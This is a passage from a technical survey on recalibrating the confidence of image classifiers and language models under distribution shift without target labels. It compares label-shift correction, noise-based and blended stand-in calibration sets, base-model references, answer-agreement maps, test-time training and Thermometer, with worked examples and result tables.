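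The results also support using the average prediction as the source frequency. Neutral sentences made up 59.5% of the FPB development data, but Jev gave them an average probability of only 41%. When Iqbal and colleagues gave EM the true source frequencies, Jev's ECE under shift rose from 0.107 to 0.172. Using the implicit prior instead lowered it to 0.089. With the true frequencies, EM incorrectly treats the model's bias against "neutral" as a drop in the number of neutral sentences, which makes the bias worse.

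Reweighting the classes cannot raise a probability of exactly zero. Jev gave the correct option zero probability in 0.4% to 7% of cases, depending on the dataset.

### Checking whether label shift is the right model

Saerens and colleagues test whether the frequencies have changed by comparing the likelihood of the target data under the estimated frequencies with its likelihood under the old ones. If nothing has changed, twice the log of the ratio approximately follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. In their simulation, the test detected every change of ten percentage points or more and raised no false alarms in ten unshifted runs. They recommend applying the correction only when the test is significant. But the test assumes label shift, so a change in the inputs within a class can also trigger it.

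A check of the assumption itself follows from an identity in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. Under label shift, the model's outputs on the target must be a mixture of its outputs on each source class. Suppose one sorts the outputs into three bins:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source cases of class A | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Source cases of class B | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Under label shift, 20% of the target outputs should fall in the middle bin, whatever the class frequencies are. If 35% of several hundred outputs fall there, label shift cannot be the whole explanation. A good fit is weaker evidence for label shift than a poor fit is against it, because other shifts can produce the same outputs.

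A few target labels allow a more direct check, because label shift does not change the model's accuracy within each class. If the model correctly classified 90% of fault reports in the source data but only 30 of 50 in the target data, the inputs within that class have changed and the correction is no longer justified.

Applying the label-shift correction to a different kind of shift can make predictions worse. If the change in the earlier mail example were covariate shift, the correction would raise the ECE from 0 to 0.25 and lower accuracy from 77% to 65%.

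Milder violations may do less damage. Popordanoska and colleagues tested LaSCal on photos from new camera locations and reviews by new customers, again with changed class frequencies. It still beat the source temperature for all eight models. Iqbal and colleagues, whose resampling guarantees label shift, describe their results as an optimistic case. When the task itself changes, the correction can do serious harm, as the section on small numbers of target labels shows.

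## Building a stand-in calibration set for shifted images

With images, one can build a labelled stand-in for the target as well as reweight source cases. One way is to add noise to labelled source pictures. The model then makes more mistakes, but the labels stay correct, so one can fit an ordinary temperature to the noisy pictures and use it on the target. Another way is to blend unlabelled target pictures and label the blends with the model's own predictions.

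The stand-in doesn't have to look like the target. *Pseudo-Calibration* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the log loss used to set the temperature T is a sum over correct and wrong answers. Correct answers lower T and wrong answers raise it, so two sets with the same numbers of correct and wrong answers at each confidence need nearly the same temperature.

In the earlier worked example, a model gave every answer a confidence of 0.9 and was right on 80% of the source and 60% of the target. Suppose noise lowers its accuracy on source pictures to 60% and leaves its confidence at 0.9. The fitted temperature is then 5.4, which is also the correct temperature for the target. If the noise lowers accuracy only to 70%, the temperature is 2.6 and the recovered share is 0.67. The hard part is choosing how much noise to add when there are no target labels.

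### Adding noise at every level

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, avoid the question by covering the whole range:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled validation images, and mark ten evenly spaced levels from chance up to that accuracy.
2. For each level, add Gaussian noise to the pixels and adjust its strength until accuracy falls to that level.
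3. Pool the ten versions, keep the original labels, and fit any recalibration map to the pool.

The procedure uses no target images. If a model gets 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, its accuracy across the ten levels ranges from 10% to 90% and averages 50%, so the map suits a fairly severe shift.

The tests used other kinds of damage: rotating, shifting, shearing and zooming for CIFAR-10, and corruptions such as blur, fog and compression for ImageNet. (A few of the ImageNet corruptions were themselves forms of noise, which probably helped.) These are average ECEs over all levels of damage:

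| Data | None | Temperature, clean fit | Temperature, noisy fit | Isotonic, clean fit | Isotonic, noisy fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, four networks | 0.223 | 0.159 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.077 |
| ImageNet, seven networks | 0.113 | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.139 | 0.049 |

The paper reports no oracle result, so we can't compute the recovered share. The noisy fit clearly helped on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it did little for temperature scaling, and two of the seven networks were worse calibrated than with no correction. One of them, VGG19, had an ECE of 0.057 uncorrected, 0.045 with the clean fit, and 0.093 with the noisy fit.

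The noisy temperature also raised ECE on clean images to about the uncorrected level. Isotonic regression stayed well calibrated on clean images because it can lower middling confidences a lot and high ones only a little. But its log loss under shift was worse than with no correction for ten of the eleven networks, probably because its steps can give the true class a probability close to zero. A variant that preserves the ranking of the classes mostly avoided this problem but had a somewhat higher ECE on ImageNet.

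### Matching the target's average confidence

A fixed mixture of noise levels ignores the target. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, use unlabelled target images to choose the level:

1. Make six versions of the labelled calibration images, the original and five with increasingly coarse pixels.
2. Fit a temperature on each version, and record the model's average raw confidence on it.
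3. Compute the average raw confidence on the target images.
4. Use the temperature from the version whose average confidence is closest.

A random sample of 100 target images was enough for step 3, far fewer than importance weighting needs. Comparing whole confidence distributions instead of averages made no significant difference. A simpler variant pools the six versions and fits one temperature to them, without using any target images.

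| Data | None | Source temperature | Matched version | Pooled versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.223 | 0.161 | 0.107 | 0.159 |
| Office-Home, 12 transfers | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.143 | 0.125 |
| VisDA, six models | 0.228 | 0.230 | 0.172 | 0.141 |

These results again include no oracle. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, matching gave a large gain, while CPCS and TransCal raised the ECE to 0.388 and 0.522. On Office-Home, matching was slightly worse than doing nothing.

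The individual transfers suggest why. From art to clipart, the matched version and the source temperature both gave an ECE of 0.281, which implies that matching selected the undamaged images. The model was about as confident on clipart as on art, so its average confidence didn't reveal the shift, even though the raw ECE was 0.279. The same thing happened on three other transfers. These models had gone through domain adaptation, which can raise confidence on the target images without making the predictions correct.

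### Blending unlabelled target images

Hu and colleagues build the stand-in from the target itself. Their method, PseudoCal, first appeared in 2023 and needs only the trained model and unlabelled target images:

1. Record the model's predicted class for every target image.
2. Pair images with different predicted classes, and blend each pair pixel by pixel, with 65% of one image and 35% of the other.
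3. Label each blend with the predicted class of its 65% image.
4. Run the model on the blends, and fit a temperature as if these labels were true.

The method relies on the cluster assumption, which is that images of one class lie close together and the boundaries between classes run through sparsely populated regions. Under this assumption, an image far from a boundary is probably classified correctly, and blending should leave its prediction unchanged. Misclassified images and flipped predictions are both more likely near a boundary, so the flipped blends stand in for the model's real errors.

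Without blending, every prediction agrees with its own label, so calibration is fitted as if the model were perfect. On one transfer from ImageNet photographs to sketches, fitting without blending raised the ECE from 0.347 to 0.657, while the 65% blend lowered it to 0.084. Near 50%, too many predictions flip and disagree with their labels. Ratios between 60% and 80% worked best on Office-Home.

The oracle is a temperature fitted on target labels. The first four rows average over six domain adaptation methods, and the fifth averages over three.

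| Data | None | Source temperature | PseudoCal | Oracle | Recovered share, source temperature | Recovered share, PseudoCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.052 | 0.025 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Office-Home | 0.171 | 0.095 | 0.052 | 0.022 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| VisDA | 0.162 | 0.127 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| DomainNet | 0.126 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Office-Home, some classes absent from target | 0.148 | 0.111 | 0.062 | 0.036 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
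| Street scenes, classified pixel by pixel | 0.155 | 0.119 | 0.109 | 0.025 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

The method recovers 70% to 85% without any labels, which is impressive and far steadier than importance weighting on the same models. But nearly all of these models had already adapted to the target images, which tends to sort the images into the clusters the method depends on. For the street-scene models, which had not adapted, the share was only 36%.

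PseudoCal also needs a reasonably good model. Hu and colleagues applied it at several points during one model's training:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Raw ECE | ECE with PseudoCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.215 | 0.739 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.077 | 0.349 |
| 50 | 37% | 0.117 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 49% | 0.223 | 0.037 |

A barely trained model can give the same wrong answer before and after blending, which the fit counts as a success. Accuracy alone does not determine how well the method works, though. On ImageNet sketches, the recovered share was 0.87 for a model with 34% accuracy and 0.21 for one with 22%. The method can also worsen calibration when the raw error is already small. On one transfer to DSLR photographs, it raised ECE from 0.046 to 0.066.

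### Newer tests and a cruder recipe

Roschewitz and colleagues later objected that random distortions help only as far as they capture the changes the model will encounter. Their 2025 comparison on eight realistic shifts didn't include any of the three methods above. It did test a much cruder stand-in, made by adding pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the ordinary calibration set. The number of added pictures was about 10% of the set's size.

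Adding the textures beat every calibration map fitted without them on all eight tasks. Temperature scaling with the textures did at least as well as a method designed for shift, and the choice of map made no significant difference once the textures were included. None of the model's classes is correct for a picture of gravel, so such pictures presumably raise the fitted temperature. That would also explain why calibration on source data sometimes became much worse. The method needs no target images, labelled or unlabelled, but the size of its correction isn't tied to the size of the shift.

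The textures are less suitable for ensembles. When Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of three models, using the textures often made calibration worse on both source and target. Averaging already lowers confidence where the models disagree, so lowering it further may make the ensemble underconfident. Under shift, fitting an ordinary temperature to each model before averaging worked better than fitting one afterwards.

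*DA-Cal* (2026), a paper on labelling every pixel of an image, criticises PseudoCal for blending whole images when errors depend on position within the image. This could explain the weak street-scene result, but so could the lack of adaptation.

### Training for shifts nobody has seen

Another approach is to train the classifier so that its confidence holds up under shift in the first place. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, first posted in August 2025, start from the idea that shifts mostly alter fine visual detail, such as texture and noise, on which networks lean too heavily. Their method changes the later part of training:

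1. In each epoch, remove fine detail from a random portion of the training images, much as strong JPEG compression does.
2. Compute the gradient of the main loss on the mixture of filtered and original images, g, and the gradient of a calibration loss on the originals alone, h.
3. If g · h is negative, a step that improves the main loss would worsen calibration on the source. Replace g with

g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) · h,

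which removes the conflicting part.

Step 3 matters because blurred training images make the model underconfident on sharp ones. On clean CIFAR-10, filtering alone gave an ECE of 0.115, while the full method gave 0.007.

The method needs no target images, but it does need the training data, control over training and about 18% more training time. These are ECEs under shift, with temperatures fitted on source data:

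| Data | Ordinary training | Ordinary, with temperature | Frequency method | Frequency method, with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.235 | 0.172 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.412 | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.076 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, corrupted | 0.258 | 0.362 | 0.124 | 0.112 |
| Office-Home, unseen style | 0.365 | 0.151 | 0.204 | 0.139 |

The frequency method clearly beats temperature scaling on corrupted images. On Office-Home, where the shift is between styles such as photographs and clipart, temperature scaling does better than the frequency method, and combining the two gains only 0.012 over temperature scaling alone.

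Part of the improvement comes from the main loss, an existing one called dual focal loss, which discourages both over- and underconfidence. On tissue slides from new hospitals, ordinary training gave an ECE of 0.122, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.062. Dual focal loss alone gave 0.027, and the full method gave 0.024. Filtering helps much more on corrupted CIFAR-10, where dual focal loss alone gave 0.162. This is expected if the corruptions mostly affect fine detail.

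Roschewitz and colleagues did not test this method, but they found that older calibration losses gave no consistent advantage once they also fitted a recalibration map. Without a map, combining two of these losses (label smoothing and entropy regularisation) halved the ECE on two of the datasets. In *Beyond Accuracy*, an output layer based on Gaussian processes roughly halved overconfidence on heavily clouded satellite images at similar accuracy. Retraining an existing classifier just to improve calibration is therefore hard to justify, unless the expected shift is image corruption.

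### When equal confidence hides unequal reliability

All these stand-ins rely on the earlier assumption that, at each confidence level, the model is right about as often on the stand-in as on the target. A single temperature can tolerate some violations that average out, but the assumption must broadly hold. *Expectation Consistency Loss* argues that PseudoCal's success depends on how closely its blended images resemble the target.

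The assumption fails when the target images include a class the classifier wasn't trained on. Suppose a wildlife classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time on the species it knows. At a new site, 30% of the photographs show wild boar, which it labels "badger" with the same confidence. Accuracy falls to 63%, and the right temperature is 4.1. Matching on average confidence would select the undamaged source images, whose temperature is 1, and leave an ECE of 0.27. Blending also fails if a boar keeps its "badger" label as often as a real badger does. Using noise at every level would raise the temperature, but by an amount unrelated to the number of boars. Hu and colleagues leave targets with unknown classes to future work.

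A misleading cue that reverses can do even more damage. Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels by the background, again with confidence 0.9. In the source, 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand, so it is right 90% of the time. If only 10% of the target animals stand on their usual background, accuracy drops to 10% while the confidences stay at 0.9. The ECE is then 0.8, and with two classes no temperature can bring it below 0.4. But even 20 labelled target pictures would expose the problem, since we would expect about two correct answers instead of 18.

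## Calibrating language models from their own signals

The image methods in the last section don't carry over easily to text, because blending two questions usually gives nonsense. But language models offer two other signals that need no labels. Most chatbots start as a base model, trained only to predict the next token, and the base model is often better calibrated than the chatbot made from it. Also, when a model is asked the same question several times, answers that recur are more often right. Neither pattern always holds, and unlabelled data alone cannot show when one fails.

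### What tuning does to a base model's confidence

Pretraining minimises log loss on the next token, which rewards accurate probabilities. Later tuning mainly rewards following instructions and giving answers that people prefer. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama models with their tuned versions on seven tasks. Every tuned version had a higher average ECE than its base model.

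A base model needs the right prompt, however. Without examples to follow, it often doesn't reply with a letter at all, so the probabilities of A, B, C and D are all low and it looks underconfident. He and colleagues separate the two effects:

P(letter) = P(letter | the reply starts with a letter) × P(the reply starts with a letter).

The first factor is the confidence we want. Including five solved questions in the prompt brought the second factor close to 1, and the large base models were then well calibrated.

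He and colleagues also tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama on a trivial task, picking a given word from four options. Training only the reply format left calibration on exam questions about as good as before. Training the choice of letter made the model overconfident on those questions, although the task was unrelated to them.

They then used the base model to calibrate the tuned one. If b is the base model's distribution over the options and p is the tuned model's distribution at temperature T, they chose the T that minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

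Σₓ Σₖ bₖ(x) · log( bₖ(x) / pₖ(x; T) ).

The formula contains no labels, although the prompts used five solved examples per task. Of the methods tested on Llama-2-Chat 70B, only this one improved on the raw scores for every task.

### When the two models disagree

In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that this matching can make the tuned model underconfident. They attribute this to the questions on which the two models choose different answers. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and the tuned model gives A a probability of 0.95 while the base model gives it 0.4. No temperature can move A below 0.5, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, and every question like this pushes T up.

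Disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA) drops the questions on which the base and tuned models disagree and fits the temperature T on the rest. Whether this helps depends on which model is right when they disagree. Suppose every question has two options. The base model assigns each of its answers a probability of 0.7 and gets 70% right. The tuned model assigns each of its answers a probability of 0.95 and agrees with the base model on 80% of questions.

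| | Tuned model right in 70% of disagreements | Tuned model right in 30% of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the tuned model | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Confidence after matching on all questions | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Confidence after DACA | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the first case, DACA reduces the error from 0.16 to 0.08. In the second, matching on all questions is exactly right, but DACA makes the model overconfident. DACA therefore assumes that tuning mostly changed answers for the better. This is usually plausible, but the unlabelled data can't be used to check it because they look the same in both cases.

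Luo and colleagues tested DACA on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. These are average ECEs over the subjects:

| Model | Raw | DACA | Temperature fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA calibrated three of the four models better than a temperature fitted on labelled data did. But each fitted temperature came from one subject's small validation set, so it was a noisy estimate of the best temperature.

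The base model can also come from a different family than the model being calibrated. On medical exam questions, Gemma-3-12B's base model reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070, and Llama-3-8B's reduced it to 0.080. Gemma's base model was itself better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.095 for Llama's.

### Scoring free-form answers

DACA needs a fixed list of options, which P(True) supplies ("Yes" or "No"). *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores free-form answers directly. It feeds the question and the tuned model's answer to the base model, and uses the average probability the base model gives to the answer's tokens as the confidence. This requires running a second model on every answer. A variant that needs less computation learns a linear map from the tuned model's last-layer activations to the base model's, so only the base model's output layer has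 to run. Learning the map requires no labels.

The ECEs below are averages over three tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first four datasets have free-form answers.

| Data | Raw | Base model | Linear map | Temperature fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.078 |
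| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.082 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.143 |
| Average | 0.370 | 0.164 | 0.186 | 0.087 |

The recovered share is 0.73 for the base model and 0.65 for the linear map when the labelled temperature is the oracle. Excluding MMLU, where the labelled temperature did oddly badly, lowers the shares to 0.64 and 0.57. This is a large improvement for a method without labels, but an ECE above 0.25 on Natural Questions and SQuAD is still poor.

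Averaging over tokens may be part of the problem. Suppose a wrong name has four tokens, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 1, 1 and 1, because the first token determines the rest. The average is 0.83, but the probability of the whole name is only 0.3.

### What a calibrated reference can guarantee

Neither DACA nor BaseCal guarantees an improvement. Kong and colleagues prove one for any pair of models in which the second, the reference, is calibrated. In the earlier example, the first model gives 10% or 70%, equally often, and the reference always gives 50%. Their method has three steps:

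1. Record both models' outputs on unlabelled cases.
2. Find every corrected version of the first model that could be calibrated at the same time as the reference. Here, these are all pairs of probabilities that average 50%.
3. Choose the version closest to the original outputs, using the distance that belongs to the chosen loss. For the Brier score this is squared distance, which gives 20% and 80%.

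If the original outputs already belong to the set in step 2, the two models are mutually calibrated, and no correction is certain to help. Otherwise, the correction lowers the expected loss by at least the distance moved in step 3. To see why, let a and b be the true rates in the two halves. The Brier score falls by

½[(0.1 − a)² + (0.7 − b)²] − ½[(0.2 − a)² + (0.8 − b)²] = 0.1(a + b) − 0.09.

A calibrated reference implies a + b = 1, which gives the improvement of 0.01 mentioned earlier. With a bad reference, the correction can do harm. If the true overall rate is r, then a + b = 2r and the gain is 0.2r − 0.09. The correction therefore helps if r is above 45%, halfway between the averages of the two models, and does harm if r is lower. Kong and colleagues prove that, in general, the guaranteed gain shrinks with the square root of the reference's calibration error.

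The method used base models as references for three tuned models with about 8 billion parameters, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. It lowered average ECE across the six combinations from 0.177 to 0.069, compared with 0.090 for DACA and 0.051 for a temperature fitted on labels. But it and DACA, which also needs no labels, both lowered the Brier score from 0.187 to about 0.16, so the two are probably about equally good overall.

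Each method also had a weak case. On CommonsenseQA, DACA lowered the ECE of Ministral-3-8B only from 0.169 to 0.167. The base model's ECE was 0.135, so its confidences were not much better calibrated than the tuned model's. Kong and colleagues' method reached 0.057 with the same base model as its reference. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, DACA reached an ECE of 0.045, compared with 0.134 for Kong and colleagues' method.

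### Checking an answer against a second one

The other signal, agreement between repeated answers, normally takes many samples per question, which is expensive for reasoning models that write long chains of thought. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, a revision of a paper from April 2026, need only two answers per question:

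1. For each unlabelled question, generate an answer and record a raw score, such as the average token probability.
2. Generate a second answer, and record 1 if the two final answers match and 0 if they don't.
3. Fit an isotonic regression that predicts a match from the raw score.
4. In use, generate one answer and apply the fitted map to its score.

Whether two answers match is weak evidence about a single question, but the map pools many questions. If 70% of the pairs match among questions with a raw score near 0.9, the average chance of repeating an answer at that score is about 0.7. Ordinary recalibration also pools questions, since each answer is either right or wrong.

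Zollo and colleagues prove that the calibration error, measured against the chance of repetition, shrinks roughly like n^(−1/6) with n questions. This is slow, since halving the bound takes about 64 times as many questions. The guarantee also doesn't cover correctness. At each confidence level,

|accuracy − confidence| ≤ |repetition rate − confidence| + |accuracy − repetition rate|,

and more unlabelled questions shrink only the first term on the right.

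The tests covered nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on two maths datasets and three datasets of factual questions. A second version of the method trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict matches, then uses the classifier's output as the raw score. The results below use 400 unlabelled questions from the same dataset as the test questions.

| Method | ECE | Brier score |
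|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.197 | 0.222 |
| Agreement map on token probability | 0.069 | 0.167 |
| Agreement map on learned score | 0.083 | 0.162 |
| Agreement over 100 samples per question | 0.090 | 0.125 |
| Learned score and map, fitted on labels | 0.051 | 0.147 |

With the last row as the oracle, the recovered shares for ECE are 0.88 and 0.78. The maps have a lower ECE than the 100-sample agreement they are meant to predict, probably because they give many different questions the same confidence, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The Brier score shows that the 100 samples are much more informative.

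Since this method needs no labels, one can refit it whenever the questions change. Zollo and colleagues also tested what happens without refitting, when the map comes from other languages or another dataset:

| Shift | Raw token probability | Map on token probability | Map on learned score | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| Between maths sets | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
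| Between factual question sets | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

The map on token probabilities was the best calibrated without shift, but it did worse than the raw scores when transferred between maths sets. The same token probability seems to correspond to different rates of agreement in the two sets. The learned score transferred better, although it gained almost nothing on maths. Refitting requires two answers per question, so it is usually worth doing.

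In the same paper, Zollo and colleagues found that a base model's probabilities are a poor indicator of whether a reasoning model's answer is right. For five Qwen3 models, they computed the probability that the base model gave to the tuned model's whole response. The average AUROC, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, was 0.39, so the base models tended to favour wrong answers. Agreement over 100 samples had an AUROC of 0.83. The researchers suggest that long chains of thought look too unlike the base model's training text. The base-model methods are therefore better suited to short, direct answers.

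### Training on the target questions

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, published in October 2026, use agreement to train the model itself. Test-time calibration learning (TTCL) applies reinforcement learning to unlabelled target questions:

1. Generate 32 answers to each question, each with a stated confidence c.
2. Reward the reasoning and the answer if the answer matches the most common one.
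3. Reward the stated confidence with −(c − q)², where q is the share of samples that gave the same answer.

The second reward is highest when c equals q. Keeping the rewards apart means that a badly stated confidence doesn't count against good reasoning.

Without a safeguard, the training can create a feedback loop. As the model learns to give the most common answer, that answer becomes more common, which raises both q and the confidence that earns the highest reward. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on competition maths, on some questions the model settled on a wrong answer with confidence near 1.

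TTCL therefore takes its targets from a cache of answer frequencies, which it fills before training and updates by only 1% after each pass through the questions. After ten passes, about 90% of the cache still reflects the original model (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

The main test under shift started with Qwen3-8B after calibration training on labelled maths problems. The training worked well on other maths problems but poorly on Natural Questions, where the ECE was 0.730. TTCL on the unlabelled target questions lowered the ECE to 0.290, but the model was still very overconfident, with an average confidence of 44% and an accuracy of 15%. Applying TTCL to the original Qwen3-8B instead gave an ECE of 0.190, so the maths training did not help here.

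Unlike a recalibration map, TTCL changes the model as well as its confidence. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 12.6% to 15.0%, and scores on unrelated benchmarks changed little. But training requires access to the model's weights, and anyone who had tested the original model for safety or quality would have to test it again after training. Zhang and colleagues also trained and tested on the same 200 questions, so the result doesn't show how well the calibration carries over to new questions of the same kind.

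On four maths benchmarks, TTCL calibrated Qwen3-4B much better than the base-model method, BaseCal, with an average ECE of 0.112 versus 0.409. This fits the earlier finding about reasoning models. Training on the true answers to the same questions gave an average ECE of 0.028.

Zhang and colleagues prove that TTCL's calibration objective differs from the ideal one by at most 2ε, where ε is the average gap between an answer's frequency and its true chance of being correct. Both objectives lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below one half.

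### The same wrong answer every time

Agreement is misleading when a model makes the same mistake consistently. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions many times each:

| Questions | Answers | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | the right answer every time | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | the same wrong answer every time | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | a different wrong answer each time | 0 | 0 |

The model repeats its answer on 80 questions but is right on only 60 of them. Answers with confidence 1 are therefore 75% accurate, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. More samples would not change this. The two-answer method would learn to give these answers a confidence of 1, and TTCL would train the model to state that confidence. The cache wouldn't help, because the wrong answers were already consistent before training. A base model may not help either, since it probably learned the same misconceptions from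 the same text.

The results of Zollo and colleagues suggest that this matters more for facts than for maths. On maths, agreement over 100 samples had an ECE of 0.037, and the method fitted on labels had 0.038. On factual questions, agreement had an ECE of 0.144 and the fitted method had 0.064. One possible reason is that a model with a false belief tends to give the same wrong answer each time, while its calculation slips may vary between attempts. Some of the gap could also come from the scoring, which compared strings and may have marked correct answers as wrong when they were worded differently.

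A calibrated reference could correct the confidence in this example, even if it only assigned every answer a confidence of 60%, the overall accuracy. The agreement scores average 80%, which contradicts the reference. Kong and colleagues' method would lower the confidence of 1 to 0.75 and leave the confidence of 0 unchanged, and both values would be correct. The method still couldn't identify which of the 80 repeated answers are wrong. It would also need a source for the 60%, such as a few target labels, a model without the same misconceptions, or a predictor trained on other labelled tasks, which the next section covers.

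## Learning the correction from many other domains

A task may have no labels while dozens of other tasks do. If a model is far too confident about law but only slightly too confident about biology, the labelled questions in those subjects provide some information about how calibration error varies with the kind of question. One can try to learn that relation and use it to predict the correction for a new subject from its unlabelled questions.

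### Errors that cancel in the average

*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) shows why a single correction may not be enough. A language model had an ECE of only 0.02 on five pooled exam subjects, but its ECE was higher on each subject separately, reaching 3.5 times the pooled value on virology. The model was overconfident in some subjects and underconfident in others, so the errors cancelled when the subjects were pooled. LLaMA-65B also had a lower ECE on all 57 MMLU subjects combined than on most of them individually.

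Part of this gap is probably an artefact, since ECE overstates the error on small samples and one subject has far fewer questions than the pool. But Li and colleagues found the same thing on XNLI, a larger dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

The mail filter in the first section had this problem too, with a confidence of 0.8 for both invoices and complaints. Someone who asks ten virology questions in a row gets the model's calibration error on virology, whatever its average error is across domains. Fitting a temperature on the pooled data can't correct this, because the model already looks calibrated on the pool.

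### From one temperature to a predicted one

Methods that learn from several labelled domains differ in how much they use the target's inputs:

| Approach | What it learns from the labelled domains | What it uses from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled temperature | one temperature for all domains together | nothing |
| Regressed temperature | a formula that turns an input's features into a temperature | the features of each input |
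| Predicted correction | a network trained to give each domain a good correction | a batch of unlabelled inputs |

In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed that several calibration domains can make up for having no target data. On Office-Home, their method's ECE was 8.86 percentage points lower than that of calibration methods built for domain adaptation, even though those methods use unlabelled target images.

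Yu and colleagues regress the temperature in four steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature on each labelled domain.
2. Run the model on every image, record its last-layer features, and attach the temperature of the image's domain.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the features.
4. Give each new image the temperature that the regression predicts for it.

These are average ECEs on new domains for one network, ResNet-50:

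| Data | Labelled domains | Raw | Pooled temperature | Regressed temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet | clean images, mildest and most severe corruption | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Microscope images of cells | 4 batches | 0.262 | 0.138 | 0.053 |
| Photos of landmarks | 30 contributors | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

On the cell data, regression needed only four labelled batches to remove most of the error that the pooled temperature had left. On the landmark data, it gained little despite having 30 labelled domains. The ImageNet test is fairly easy because the new domains are the three corruption levels between the two used for fitting. Regression beat the pooled temperature on more than half of the new domains in each dataset and was slightly worse on the others. More flexible regressions did no better.

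Yu and colleagues also adapt a known bound to this setting. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it has the form

error on the new domain ≤ average error on the known domains + ½ · distance + λ.

The average weights the known domains so that their mixture resembles the new domain, and the distance measures how much their inputs still differ. The term λ is the smallest combined error that any single map could reach on the mixture and the new domain. It is large when similar inputs need different corrections in the mixture and the new domain, and measuring it requires target labels.

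### Thermometer

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, apply the third approach to language models. The language model stays frozen. For each prompt x, it produces a vector of last-layer activations, φ(x). A small network ψ turns each vector into a positive number, and the temperature for a task is the average over its N prompts:

τ = (1/N) Σₙ ψ(φ(xₙ)).

The answers don't appear in this formula, so it works on unlabelled tasks. They appear only in the training loss, which adds up over the labelled tasks k:

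loss = Σₖ [ −Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ, τₖ) − λ · log g(τₖ) ].

The first term is the ordinary log loss of the language model at temperature τₖ. In the second, g is a broad gamma distribution with its peak at 1, which keeps the temperatures from becoming extreme. The weight λ is small here, 0.01. Each training step picks a task at random, draws 128 of its labelled questions, averages the network's outputs to get a temperature, and adjusts the network to lower the loss. Unlike the regression above, this method doesn't require fitting a temperature for each task first.

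In the main test, Shen and colleagues used Llama-2-Chat 7B on MMLU. They trained the network on 56 subjects, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for all 57. They ran the same test on 23 tasks from BIG-bench, a much more varied collection, and with a second model, FLAN-T5-XL. For free-form answers, they calibrated P(True), training on six reading datasets and testing on six others. The oracle is a temperature fitted on the test task's labels.

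| Model and data | Raw ECE | Pooled | Thermometer | Oracle | Recovered share, pooled | Recovered share, Thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Llama, BIG-bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Llama, free-form answers | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
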